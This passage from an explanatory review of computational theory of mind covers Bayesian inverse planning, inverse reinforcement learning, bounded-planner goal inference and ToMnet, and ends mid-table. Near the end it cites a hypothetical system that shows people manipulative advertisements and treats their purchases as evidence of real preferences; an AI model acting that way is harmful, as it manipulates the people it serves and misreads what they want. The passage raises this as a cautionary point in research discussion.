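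Baker and colleagues compared BToM with three simpler models. TrueBelief assumes that the agent knows where every truck is, so it is an MDP planner like those in the maze experiments. NoCost allows false beliefs but puts no penalty on walking. MotionHeuristic doesn't represent planning or mental states. It predicts each rating from the agent's movement towards one place or another, using ten weights fitted to people's ratings. The last column of the table is for a second experiment, in which people inferred where food carts were.

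| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief does fairly well on desires, because students usually end up at a truck they like. Its failure on beliefs shows that participants didn't simply report what was really behind the building. NoCost fails on beliefs because, if walking is free, a student loses nothing by looking behind the building, so his detour hardly indicates what he expected to find there. Both models also do worse than BToM on desires, which supports the claim that people infer beliefs and desires together. The 2011 paper tested another reduced model, in which the agent has beliefs but never updates them. It scored 0.61 on desires and 0.39 on beliefs, since it could explain a student who turned back only by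 giving him implausible beliefs from the start.

MotionHeuristic, the most serious rival to BToM, matched people's belief ratings about as well, with a correlation of 0.77 against 0.78, without representing any beliefs. Baker and colleagues object that its predictions mostly fall into two tight clusters, whereas people's ratings cover a wider range. But the correlation of 0.77 means that, in these scenes, a fixed association between walking behind the building and expecting a truck there is nearly enough to match people's belief ratings. A good score on those ratings alone would not show that a system reasons about beliefs. The heuristic did much worse on desires, at 0.62, probably because the student often never reaches the truck he wants most.

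### Working out what the agent saw

In Experiment 2, participants instead knew the agent's preferences and had to work out where three food carts were. The carts sold Afghan, Burmese and Colombian food and stood in the north, west and east of a building, but the pictures did not show which was where. The agent preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian. The Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed, while the Colombian one was always open. Six arrangements of the carts and four combinations of open and closed made 24 possible worlds. The 176 participants, recruited online, saw 19 paths and rated how likely each arrangement was.

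In one path, the agent looks at the north spot and then the west spot, before returning to the north to eat. The Afghan cart can't be in the north, because the agent would not have left it if it was open or returned to it if it was closed. The Colombian cart can't be there either, because the agent would not settle for its last choice without checking the east. So the Burmese cart is in the north. The agent gave up its search after seeing the west spot, so it must have found the Afghan cart there, closed. That leaves the Colombian cart in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and BToM's inference matched theirs.

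To reach this answer, BToM plans for each of the 24 worlds and each belief the agent might start with, calculates how probable the path is in each case, and adds up the results for each arrangement of the carts. Over all 19 paths, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.91, against 0.61 for MotionHeuristic. The heuristic's figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.83), but the comparison still favours BToM. Baker and colleagues had to build a new heuristic with 48 weights for this experiment, whereas BToM kept the same account of seeing, believing and planning and needed only a new value of β. If a system had learned which movements go with which ratings of the student, those associations would not apply to this experiment.

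### Agreement with people and accuracy about agents

As in the maze experiments, these correlations measure agreement with human judgments, not accuracy about the agent. A model that reproduced human misjudgments would therefore score better than one that avoided them. The student was a triangle on a screen, so there was no fact about what he believed for the participants or the model to get right. The researchers also fitted β to people's ratings, not to behaviour.

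Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan efficiently when they walk to food, because that is an ancient problem, and may be right to expect the same of others. In other areas, people may wrongly assume that others act rationally, in which case BToM would be a good model of how observers interpret actions but a poor model of how agents choose them.

### The cost of inverting a planner

BToM takes a lot of computation because it has to run a planner many times. In the 2011 version, the reward for each truck can take seven values from −20 to 100, which gives 343 combinations for three trucks. For each combination, the program has to find an approximately optimal plan for every belief that the student might hold. A fourth truck would raise the number of combinations to 2,401. Approximate methods can handle POMDPs with millions of states, but an observer has to solve one for every desire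 it considers.

The researchers also had to supply BToM's hypotheses. They specified that there were three trucks and two spots, that students like trucks to different degrees, and that each step takes the same effort. If a student went behind the building to make a phone call, BToM could only interpret the walk as a search for lunch.

The amount of computation depends partly on how the program searches. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) worked on a harder version of goal inference, in which the observer sees a single snapshot of the agent and no actions. An earlier method simulated complete journeys and discarded those that did not pass through the place in the snapshot. In a grid of 49 squares, it needed over 300,000 simulated journeys for each goal. Chandra and colleagues adapted a technique from computer graphics, in which programs trace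 rays of light backwards from the camera instead of forwards from every lamp. Their program starts at the place in the snapshot and simulates the agent's future forwards and its past backwards, so every journey passes through the right place. It needed about ten journeys per goal, and its inferences correlated strongly with those of 200 people. It still considers every possible goal in turn, so its running time grows with the number of goals.

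### Sentences about beliefs

People also describe beliefs in words, which can express much more than a rating scale with three options. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) showed 100 people a player who collects keys from boxes to unlock doors and reach a gem, and asked how likely sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1" were to be true. In their model, a language model translates the sentence into logic, and inverse planning calculates how well it fits the player's moves. For example, if the player needs a blue key and walks past box 1, the player probably doesn't think there is one inside. The model's results had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings, but the model assumed that the player knew where all the keys were, so it could not handle false beliefs.

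Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, removed this assumption. They gave each expression a probability threshold, fitted to people's ratings. The player thinks that a key "might" be in a box if they give this a probability of at least 0.20, "believes" it at 0.75, and thinks that it "must" be there at 0.95. The player "knows" something if they believe it and it is true. This model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, compared with 0.10 for a version in which the player's beliefs were always true. The highest correlation for GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, was 0.52.

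To keep exact inference feasible, Ying and colleagues built each initial belief by distributing three equal portions of probability over the possible worlds, so every initial probability is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The model can therefore represent a player who thinks one box is more likely than another to hold a key. But only a probability of 1 reaches the 0.75 or 0.95 threshold, so the model cannot represent a player who initially believes that a key is in a box without being certain.

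### Relationships as part of the environment

Walls and distances are not the only things that make an action costly. If two people bite from the same burrito, an observer is likely to infer that they are close, as well as that they like burritos. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added this kind of inference by splitting the cost of an action into physical effort and discomfort:

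discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk measures how much the action exposes two people to each other, and intimacy runs from 0 for a formal relationship to 1 for a very close one. The parameter γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. The planner weighs discomfort against effort and reward, so how strongly an action suggests a close relationship depends on the situation. Sharing a burrito bite by bite is weaker evidence of closeness if the only knife is far away, or if both people are very hungry.

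In six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants, people read short stories and judged what the characters wanted, how close their relationship was, or how much effort the alternatives would have taken. The model's correlations with the average judgments were about 0.99. The predictions of a version without discomfort barely changed with the relationship, and a version with only discomfort missed the effects of hunger and distant knives. Chen and colleagues also fitted the model's weights to stories about food and then applied them to other kinds of closeness, such as sharing a bed or confiding a secret, and the correlation was still 0.98. These correlations are for averages over many stories and participants, and averaging removes much of the variation that a model of individual judgments would have to explain.

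Unlike a grid, the stories don't come with a list of possible actions. Chen and colleagues used a language model to propose what the characters could have done instead and to rate each option for risk, effort and how well it satisfied their desire. The inverse planner then compared only a handful of options.

### A programming language for models of minds

Researchers have had to write a new program for nearly every experiment of this kind. According to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*, such a program could take weeks to write and days to run. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a language called memo to make this easier. Its basic instructions include *knows*, *wants*, *thinks* and *chooses*, and its programs run on graphics processors. MIT reports that they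 can be up to three times shorter than equivalent programs and in some cases 3,000 times faster.

memo also catches a common mistake. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali in a bar but does not know which one he will choose. In an ordinary probabilistic language, a programmer can easily let her choice depend on where Ali really goes, and the program then predicts that they are almost certain to meet. memo rejects such a program, because it keeps track of which agent knows what.

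Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* that a theory of mind is more like a language of this sort than like any one program written in it. They point out that the original food-truck code mixes rules about minds with rules about walls and walking distances, so it models how people reason about students at food trucks, not theory of mind itself. In their version, ordinary Python code describes the campus, and memo handles the student's knowledge, wishes and choices.

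Chandra and colleagues also describe memo-junior, a reduced version of memo without the instructions *thinks* and *observes*. It can still express what an agent wants and knows, but not that the agent is mistaken. They apply both languages to a test in which a child finds a pencil in a sweet box and has to predict what a friend outside the room will expect to find in the box. The memo program predicts that the friend will say sweets. The closest program in memo-junior predicts a pencil, which is the answer three-year-olds typically give.

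Neither language contains any facts about boxes, trucks or campuses, so somebody has to supply the possible worlds, actions and rewards. In one demonstration, Chandra and colleagues had a language model supply these. They asked it whether Travis, who lives in San Diego and has bought a plane ticket to visit a friend at a University of California campus, thinks the friend studies at Irvine. The language model listed the nine campuses, made up a table of how attractive it would be to drive, take the train or fly to each, and wrote a memo program to infer the destination. The program concluded that Travis probably does not think the friend is at Irvine, which is a short drive away. The Bayesian calculation was exact, but it used the language model's estimates of the rewards, which nobody had checked against how people travel.

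## Mistaken agents and what actions cannot settle

A woman leaves her office, walks past the café on the corner and buys coffee at another one three streets away. She may prefer the far café, or she may prefer the near one and believe that it is closed. A planner produces the same walk from either combination of belief and desire, so the walk is equally probable under both explanations. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 1, so the odds don't change. An observer who initially thought the mistaken belief three times as likely as the preference would still think so after this walk and ten more like it. Inferring beliefs and desires jointly, as BToM does, doesn't help here, because the odds between the two explanations come entirely from the prior.

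Now suppose a colleague tells her as she sets out that the near café is open, that she believes him, and that people in her position do what they want nine times out of ten. The probability that she walks on to the far café is 0.9 if she prefers it, and 0.1 if the mistaken belief was the right explanation. If she does walk on, the odds that she prefers the far café change from 1:3 to 3:1, so the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.75. If she goes into the near café instead, it falls to about 0.04.

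But she may also go to the far café out of habit, without comparing the two. The colleague's remark doesn't help the observer distinguish habit from preference, because she would walk on in either case. To tell them apart, the observer would need to see her in a different situation. If the far café moved, for example, habit might take her to its old address. Habit and preference differ in how she chooses, which the models described so far took as given.

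### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning, the engineers' counterpart of inverse planning, aims to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the reward functions that make a given policy optimal and found a great many. One is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. To choose among the candidates, they suggested preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by a wide margin. They also added an adjustable penalty that, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours rewards that are zero in most places. These rules are sensible, but the agent's behaviour cannot confirm that they lead to the right reward function.

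Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change which outcomes the agent prefers. But in softmax choice, β and the action values appear only as a product, so an agent with β = 1 acts exactly like one with β = 0.5 whose rewards and costs are all twice as large. An observer therefore can't tell from their choices which agent has weak desires and pursues them carefully, and which has strong desires and pursues them carelessly. This matters to anyone who has to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

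An observer that knows the agent is optimal can remove most of the remaining ambiguity by watching the agent in enough different environments. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied the case where the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

### Rational, anti-rational and habitual agents

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a planner *p* as anything that turns a reward function *R* into a policy *p*(*R*). A planner and a reward function are compatible with an observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. They make the observer's task as easy as possible by letting it know the environment and the agent's whole policy, so it already predicts every action perfectly and has nothing left to learn by watching. Even so, very different pairs fit the policy equally well:

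| Planner | Reward function | The woman and the far café |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best action for its reward | *R* | She wants to go there and does |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst action for its reward | −*R* | She wants to avoid it and fails as badly as possible |
| Habitual: follows π whatever the reward | 0 | She wants nothing and follows a routine |
| Greedy: maximises the immediate reward | 1 for each action in π, 0 for any other | She wants only to make the movements she makes |

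In fact any reward function at all is compatible with any policy, because the habitual planner ignores its reward. Watching the agent in new environments doesn't help, since an anti-rational agent with reward −*R* behaves like a rational one with reward *R* in all of them. This is a serious problem for a machine that is supposed to help. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function still consistent with the evidence makes its regret at least half the largest possible. (Regret is the reward the machine misses by not acting in the best way.)

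When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Given any compatible pair, a program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward, then construct the habitual or the greedy pair in a few more lines. Neither pair can therefore be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes very little code.

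Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would find reasonable is much longer than the shortest one. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price is due to this bias and how much to taste, whereas the policy contains only the prices. People also disagree about what is rational, and one person's view may change with the wording of the question. Armstrong and Mindermann call their claim about length a conjecture and their arguments for it mostly qualitative.

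The conjecture is the weaker part of the case. A reasonable pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. If people's behaviour comes from desires and biased planning, the shortest program for it may contain both. The habitual pair would then have to include that whole program and would be slightly longer than the reasonable pair. The argument may also prove too much, since a similar argument could be made against using simplicity as a guide in physics, and few people accept that conclusion. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and a degenerate pair could combine empty initial conditions with a law that lists everything that happens.

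The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. "Pick the action with the highest value" is about as long as "pick the action with the lowest value", and reversing the signs in a list of rewards barely changes its length. Which of the two programs is slightly shorter depends on the programming language, so simplicity gives no good reason to believe that people want what they pursue rather than its opposite.

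### Assumptions that people share

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable desire or a mistake. These assumptions rule out the anti-rational agent before the observer has seen any evidence, so people who see the woman drinking coffee don't wonder whether she hates it and keeps failing to avoid it. The practical question is how few of these assumptions a machine needs.

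How an agent reaches its decisions may provide further evidence of what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that he holds the unlikely pair. The two desires are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Examining her algorithm could show which desire she has, because in the first case it estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, and in the second it estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are bad. But this works only if the observer knows which parts of the algorithm represent the cards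 and which represent Bob, and nobody has labelled those parts in a human brain.

Once the observer has made such assumptions, seeing the agent in varied situations helps. If Alice could see Bob's cards, a rational Alice who wanted money would act differently from one who wanted Bob to win. Similarly, the colleague's remark about the café was informative only because the observer assumed the woman would act sensibly on it.

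### Agents that plan a few steps at a time

We can assume that people are sensible without assuming that their only planning errors are random slips. A man who locks himself out of his house does so because he failed to think far enough ahead, not because he wanted to be outside or made a series of random errors. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents an observer that allows for this kind of failure.

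Their model agent has a goal but makes only partial plans. It first draws a random search budget, the number of states it will examine. It then searches ahead, favouring states with a low estimated total distance, which is the distance to the state plus a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal. When the budget runs out, it adopts the plan leading to the state it selected last. It draws a new budget and searches again when it completes that plan, or earlier if something unexpected happens. It may therefore walk into a dead end that a longer search would have revealed.

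The observer's algorithm, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS), keeps a collection of hypotheses called *particles*. Each consists of a possible goal and a possible plan for reaching it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws goals from the prior, gives every particle the same weight and leaves its plan empty.
2. At each time step, it simulates every particle's next move. If a particle's plan has run out, the model agent's search extends it.
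3. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of what the observer saw, given the simulated move. Because the observer's view may be slightly noisy, a particle that predicted the wrong move loses most of its weight but not necessarily all of it.
4. When a few particles hold nearly all the weight, it discards the light ones and copies the heavy ones. It can then vary the copies, either by proposing a goal close to where the agent is now or by replanning from the point where the simulated and observed paths diverged.
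5. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by the particles with that goal.

Suppose there are three gems and ten particles for each. The agent picks up a key, which matches the predictions of eight blue-gem particles, seven yellow-gem particles and one red-gem particle. If a wrong prediction reduced a particle's weight to zero, the probability that the agent is after each gem would now be 8/16 for blue, 7/16 for yellow and 1/16 for red. The algorithm has planned only as far as the agent has moved, or a little further, whereas a softmax observer of the kind used in the maze experiments must compute the best action in every state for every goal before it starts.

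Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two such softmax observers. One sampled states at random until it reached a limit. The other concentrated on the states in the agents' trajectories, which it had in advance, as no observer could in practice. The tasks were driving a taxi passenger to a destination, collecting gems from behind locked doors, stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and attacking computer servers. The table gives the proportion of trials in which each observer ranked the right goal first after three quarters of the trajectory, and its average computing time per step.

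| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Softmax | Softmax with trajectories in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 (2.55 s) | 0.92 (0.16 s) | 0.86 (0.12 s) |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.74 (0.86 s) | 0.33 (154 s) | 0.80 (7.01 s) |
| Block words | 5 | 0.91 (4.15 s) | 0.56 (63.6 s) | 0.96 (2.12 s) |
| Server attacks | 20 | 0.87 (28.0 s) | 0.05 (1,069 s) | 1.00 (6.00 s) |

In the gem and server tasks, the ordinary softmax observer did no better than guessing, mainly because it could not finish planning, so its scores there are poor evidence about whether agents plan a few steps at a time. The softmax observer with advance access beat SIPS in all four tasks at this stage, though in the gem task SIPS was well ahead of it after one quarter (0.74 against 0.44). The table is better evidence about the observers' speed than about how agents think. The agents that made mistakes also came from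 the planning model that SIPS assumes. When five people controlled the agent instead, SIPS ranked the right goal first in 79% of the gem trials and 73% of the block trials, which is better evidence that the model is a fair approximation of human planning.

The two kinds of observer differ most when an agent fails. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed people an agent that wanted a red gem behind two doors. It used its only key on the first door instead of fetching two more, and got stuck at the second. People recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened, though they could see that the agent would never reach the gem. The limited-planner observer made the same inference. The softmax observer treated the failure as evidence about the goal, so at that moment it lowered the probability of the red gem and favoured a yellow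 one, the only gem still within reach without a key.

Alanqary and colleagues' model also allows for slips in carrying out a plan and temporary confusion about the goal, as when somebody who wants to spell "pear" stacks the blocks as "paer". In the gem task, its inferences correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 people. On trajectories that contained only slips, simpler models with random action noise did slightly better. The researchers note that the same mistake can often have several explanations. Somebody who turns back for their keys one step out of the door has probably made a slip, while somebody who turns back at the bus stop has probably planned badly, but nothing in the movement itself separates the two kinds of mistake. The researchers designed their trajectories to make one explanation more likely than the others.

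Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to SIPS. SIPS assumes that the agent is trying to reach its goal, which is a normative assumption, and it takes a list of possible goals from the programmer. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes the restriction to a preset list by generating possible goals from the observed scene. For instance, if the agent has put the letter *i* on top of *n*, the program proposes "pink" as a word the agent may be spelling, then tests that guess against the agent's later moves.

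### The cost of assuming the wrong mistakes

The harm from a wrong assumption is hard to measure with people, because nobody has independent access to their reward functions. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated agents with known rewards and known biases. They created each bias by changing one part of an otherwise rational planner. Short-sighted agents ignored distant rewards, for example, and optimistic ones overestimated the chance of good outcomes. An observer that mistook a biased agent for a softmax one could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the agent's behaviour and kept to its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because it ignored a larger one further away. A softmax observer inferred that the near reward was worth nearly as much as the far one.

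An observer that knows an agent's bias can learn more about its preferences from some biased agents than from rational ones, because a rational agent may act the same way under different preferences. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way however much they valued speed. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who valued speed enough left the road to overtake. With four possible reward functions, an observer could gain at most about 1.39 nats of information (the natural logarithm of 4). It gained 0.696 nats from the drivers with the three-step horizon and 0.004 from those with the seven-step horizon.

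Chan and colleagues also found that, in many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still worked much better than assuming softmax choice. Even a rough estimate of how far ahead a particular agent plans would therefore be useful, but whether the observer can get one depends on where it watches the agent.

### Environments that reveal an agent's limits

Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, looked for environments that show how far ahead an agent plans and how much it can remember. Their simulated agents moved through a branching tree with hidden rewards. Before choosing a path from the root to the end of a branch, an agent could click on branching points to reveal their rewards, with a penalty of 1 per click. Each agent looked one, two or three levels ahead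 and remembered the last two or the last five rewards it had revealed. For each tree, the researchers calculated how much an observer could expect to learn about these limits from the agent's clicks and choices.

In trees with only two levels of branching, agents with all three planning horizons behaved almost identically, so the observer could identify the horizon no better than by guessing. With five levels, it identified all three horizons correctly from five trajectories each. No tree was best for every purpose. When the observer had to infer both horizon and memory, it identified the right combination most often with four levels in one test, but could expect to learn the most with five.

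The calculation is slow because it repeats the inference for many simulated agents in every tree. Dubey and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the result, and its ranking of eight trees agreed closely with the exact one (rank correlation 0.905). In the test with both limits, however, simply picking the largest tree found the same best environment. The observer also knew the agents' rewards throughout, so the experiment shows how to find an agent's limits when its desires are known, but not how to infer both together.

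In everyday life, observers can seldom redesign the environment, but they can choose whom to watch and for how long. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, give the example of following a friend to find a good restaurant, which is worthwhile only if she is hungry and knows where to go. In their game, players needed an amulet held by one of several wizards, and could either search themselves or use a turn to watch another character who might know which wizard had it. The model used particles derived from SIPS to infer that character's goal and beliefs, though it assumed near-optimal planning. It then compared the expected value of watching with that of searching at once. In four experiments, its predictions of how long people would watch correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with how long they actually watched.

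### Learning the biases from data

An observer might learn people's biases from examples instead of guessing them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated agents in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer that assumed random errors could not tell that the student had underestimated the work. One that assumed a preference for short-term rewards might even infer that the student enjoys writing at night.

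They represented the agent's planner as a neural network that takes a map and its rewards and outputs a policy. They added assumptions because Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that behaviour alone cannot determine both the planner and the rewards. Both methods assume that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. One also assumes that the observer knows the true rewards in some environments. It trains the network on 7,000 of these, then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the agent's behaviour in another 1,000. The other method assumes that the agent is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the real agent's behaviour.

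The researchers tested both methods on twelve kinds of agent in 14-by-14 grids. Some agents were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and some gave in to nearby temptations. To score an inferred reward function, the researchers calculated how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing it. On average, the method with some known rewards achieved 89.5% of the maximum, and the method that started from optimality achieved 86.4%. A network trained on the assumption of softmax choice achieved 79.7%, and one trained on the assumption of optimal choice achieved 67.0%.

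Learning the biases therefore helped, but using a neural network as the planner lost about as much reward as learning them had gained. For an optimal agent, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact planner also did better than that network with all five kinds of biased agent that acted without random noise, even though it did not account for their biases. But it failed badly with some noisy agents, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need a middle way between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases. Added assumptions are needed whichever network is used, but the size of the loss may be different for later planners, because the evidence comes from small simulated grids and networks from 2019.

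### Good forecasts and wrong conclusions about desires

Shah and colleagues also measured how well each observer predicted the agent's actions in new grids, where the rewards were the same but the walls had moved. The results for the optimal agent show how far predicting actions and inferring desires can come apart:

| Observer | Actions predicted correctly | True reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
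| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Network that started from optimality | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Network with neither assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |

One network predicted actions best for nearly all of the twelve kinds of agent, but it recovered only 2.6% of the reward. That figure was the same for all twelve, so its inferred rewards apparently contained no information about what any of them wanted. The network had learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch, and could attribute any part of the behaviour to either. The exact planner's low accuracy is less informative, because several actions are often equally good and an observer that names one of them counts as wrong if the agent takes another.

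A test that scores only predictions would have ranked the four observers almost in reverse order of their usefulness to someone who wanted help. As long as the woman's circumstances stay the same, an observer can predict that she will go to the far café without knowing whether the reason is a preference, a false belief or a habit. But an assistant meant to help her should reserve a table there if she prefers the far café, and tell her that the near one is open if she mistakenly thinks it is closed. Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of treating something as a rational agent to predict what it will do. *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this with a "preference stance", which people take to find out what somebody wants and help them get it.

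The danger grows if the machine can influence the person it is learning from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products. It may predict purchases very well, since the advertisements work. But it wrongly treats the purchases as rational choices, and more data of the same kind would only make it more confident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly warn that a machine should not take people's failure to reach a goal as evidence that they never wanted it.

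## ToMnet, a network that learns to predict agents

Shah and colleagues let a neural network learn how an agent plans, but they still described every agent as a planner with a reward function. Rabinowitz and colleagues' ToMnet learns to predict agents from recordings of their behaviour, without that description. They gave it no planner, list of possible goals or rule for how agents form beliefs, so it can represent agents internally in whatever way reduces its errors.

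The researchers started from the fact that people understand strangers without knowing anything about their neurons. People use a much simpler description, based on wants and beliefs, which is good enough if it helps them predict and plan. An observer network might learn a useful description of this kind by itself. The researchers also expected hand-written models to become impractical as agents and tasks grew more complex, because someone would have to work out the regularities for each new kind of agent.

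### Learning from many agents

ToMnet trains on a long series of encounters with different agents, whereas a network trained on one agent's behaviour has to be retrained to predict another. In each encounter, ToMnet receives some of one agent's past episodes, the agent's current episode up to some moment, and the state of the grid at that moment, called the *query state*. It predicts what the agent will do, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error.

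The network never receives a label identifying the agent, so to predict well across encounters, it must learn to infer the kind of agent from a few episodes. This kind of training is called *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. After slow training on many agents, the network adapts quickly to a new one without further changes to its weights.

Rabinowitz and colleagues call the knowledge in ToMnet's weights a "general theory of mind" and the network's summary of one individual an "agent-specific theory of mind". The first corresponds to a Bayesian prior over agents and the second to a posterior. BToM runs a planner many times, whereas ToMnet uses *amortised inference*, which means it does nearly all its computing during training and then needs only one pass through the network to predict an agent's behaviour from its trajectory.

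The task resembles imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy a demonstrator, but ToMnet does not have to be able to perform the behaviour it predicts. Because the agent may not see the whole grid, the best prediction is often that it will act unwisely.

### Two embeddings and a query

ToMnet consists of three networks, which the researchers train together.

The *character net* reads the past episodes. Each step reaches it as a stack of 11-by-11 layers. One layer marks the walls, one marks the agent, each object has a layer of its own, and five more layers encode the action. In all but the simplest experiment, the net turns each episode separately into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together:

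*e*_char = *f*(episode 1) + *f*(episode 2) + …

The sum is the *character embedding*, a list of two numbers in some experiments and eight in others. Because the net adds the episodes up, their order doesn't affect the embedding, and an agent with no past episodes gets a list of zeros.

The *mental-state net* reads the character embedding and the current episode up to the step before the query. It outputs the *mental-state embedding*, which is far larger than the character embedding, with 32 numbers for each of the grid's 121 squares. It can therefore record information about particular places, such as which corners the agent has already looked into.

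The *prediction net* uses the two embeddings and the query state to produce the forecast. Suppose an agent went to the blue object in all its past episodes, and in the current one it has just walked into a dead end and out again. The character embedding can encode that this agent goes for blue objects, and the mental-state embedding can encode that it has already seen the dead end. The prediction net needs both embeddings to forecast a step away from the dead end and towards the blue object.

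The researchers named the character and mental-state embeddings after what they intended each to represent. Nothing in the training requires the character embedding to contain desires or the mental-state embedding to contain beliefs. Any difference in what they encode comes from the inputs, since the character net receives only past episodes, and from training the network to predict accurately.

### Three predictions and their losses

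ToMnet makes up to three predictions about behaviour, and each has a *loss*, a number that is lower for better predictions.

The first is the next action. The network outputs a probability for each of the five actions, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the agent took:

L_action = −ln π̂(*a*)

The second prediction is which objects the agent will have consumed by the end of the episode. The network gives each object a probability of being consumed. The loss is the sum, over all objects, of the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the object's actual outcome, whether or not it was consumed.

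The third is where the agent will spend its time. For this, ToMnet predicts the *successor representation*, which assigns every square a share of the agent's remaining steps and counts earlier steps more heavily:

SR_γ(*s*) = (1/*Z*) Σ γ^Δ*t* × [1 if the agent is in square *s* after Δ*t* steps, otherwise 0]

The number γ sets how quickly later steps lose weight, and *Z* scales the shares to add up to 1. Suppose an agent is in square A, moves to B and ends the episode in C. With γ = 0.5, the three squares get shares of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, so they mostly describe where the agent is about to be. With γ = 0.99, the shares are almost equal and describe the whole route. ToMnet predicts the shares for γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The loss is the cross-entropy between the true and predicted shares, −Σ SR_γ(*s*) ln ŜR_γ(*s*), summed over the squares and the three values of γ.

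Training weights the three losses equally. Rabinowitz and colleagues used 40,000 batches of 16 agents for the simplest experiment and 2 million batches (32 million encounters) for the others. They chose network settings that looked sensible and didn't tune them, so their results are probably not the best this design could achieve.

### Random agents and the exact Bayesian answer

The first experiment used agents so simple that the researchers could calculate the best possible prediction of their actions. Each agent ignored the grid and chose randomly among five actions, with its own fixed probability for each. One agent might go left 97% of the time, while another might choose almost evenly among the five.

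The researchers drew these probabilities from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard way to generate random lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how even the lists tend to be. At α = 0.01, nearly every agent has one action that it almost always takes. At α = 3, most agents mix all five. The researchers call the agents drawn with one value of α a *species*. They sampled 1,000 agents from each species and trained a separate ToMnet on each species. Each network was given between zero and ten past actions of an agent and predicted its first action in a new grid, a task that doesn't need a mental-state net.

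Bayes' rule gives the exact answer. If an observer has seen *n* actions, of which *n*_a were action *a*, the probability that the next one is also *a* is

P(*a*) = (α + *n*_a) / (5α + *n*)

After a single observed action, the probability that the agent repeats it is therefore (α + 1) / (5α + 1).

| Evidence | Probability of that action at α = 0.01 | Probability of that action at α = 3 |
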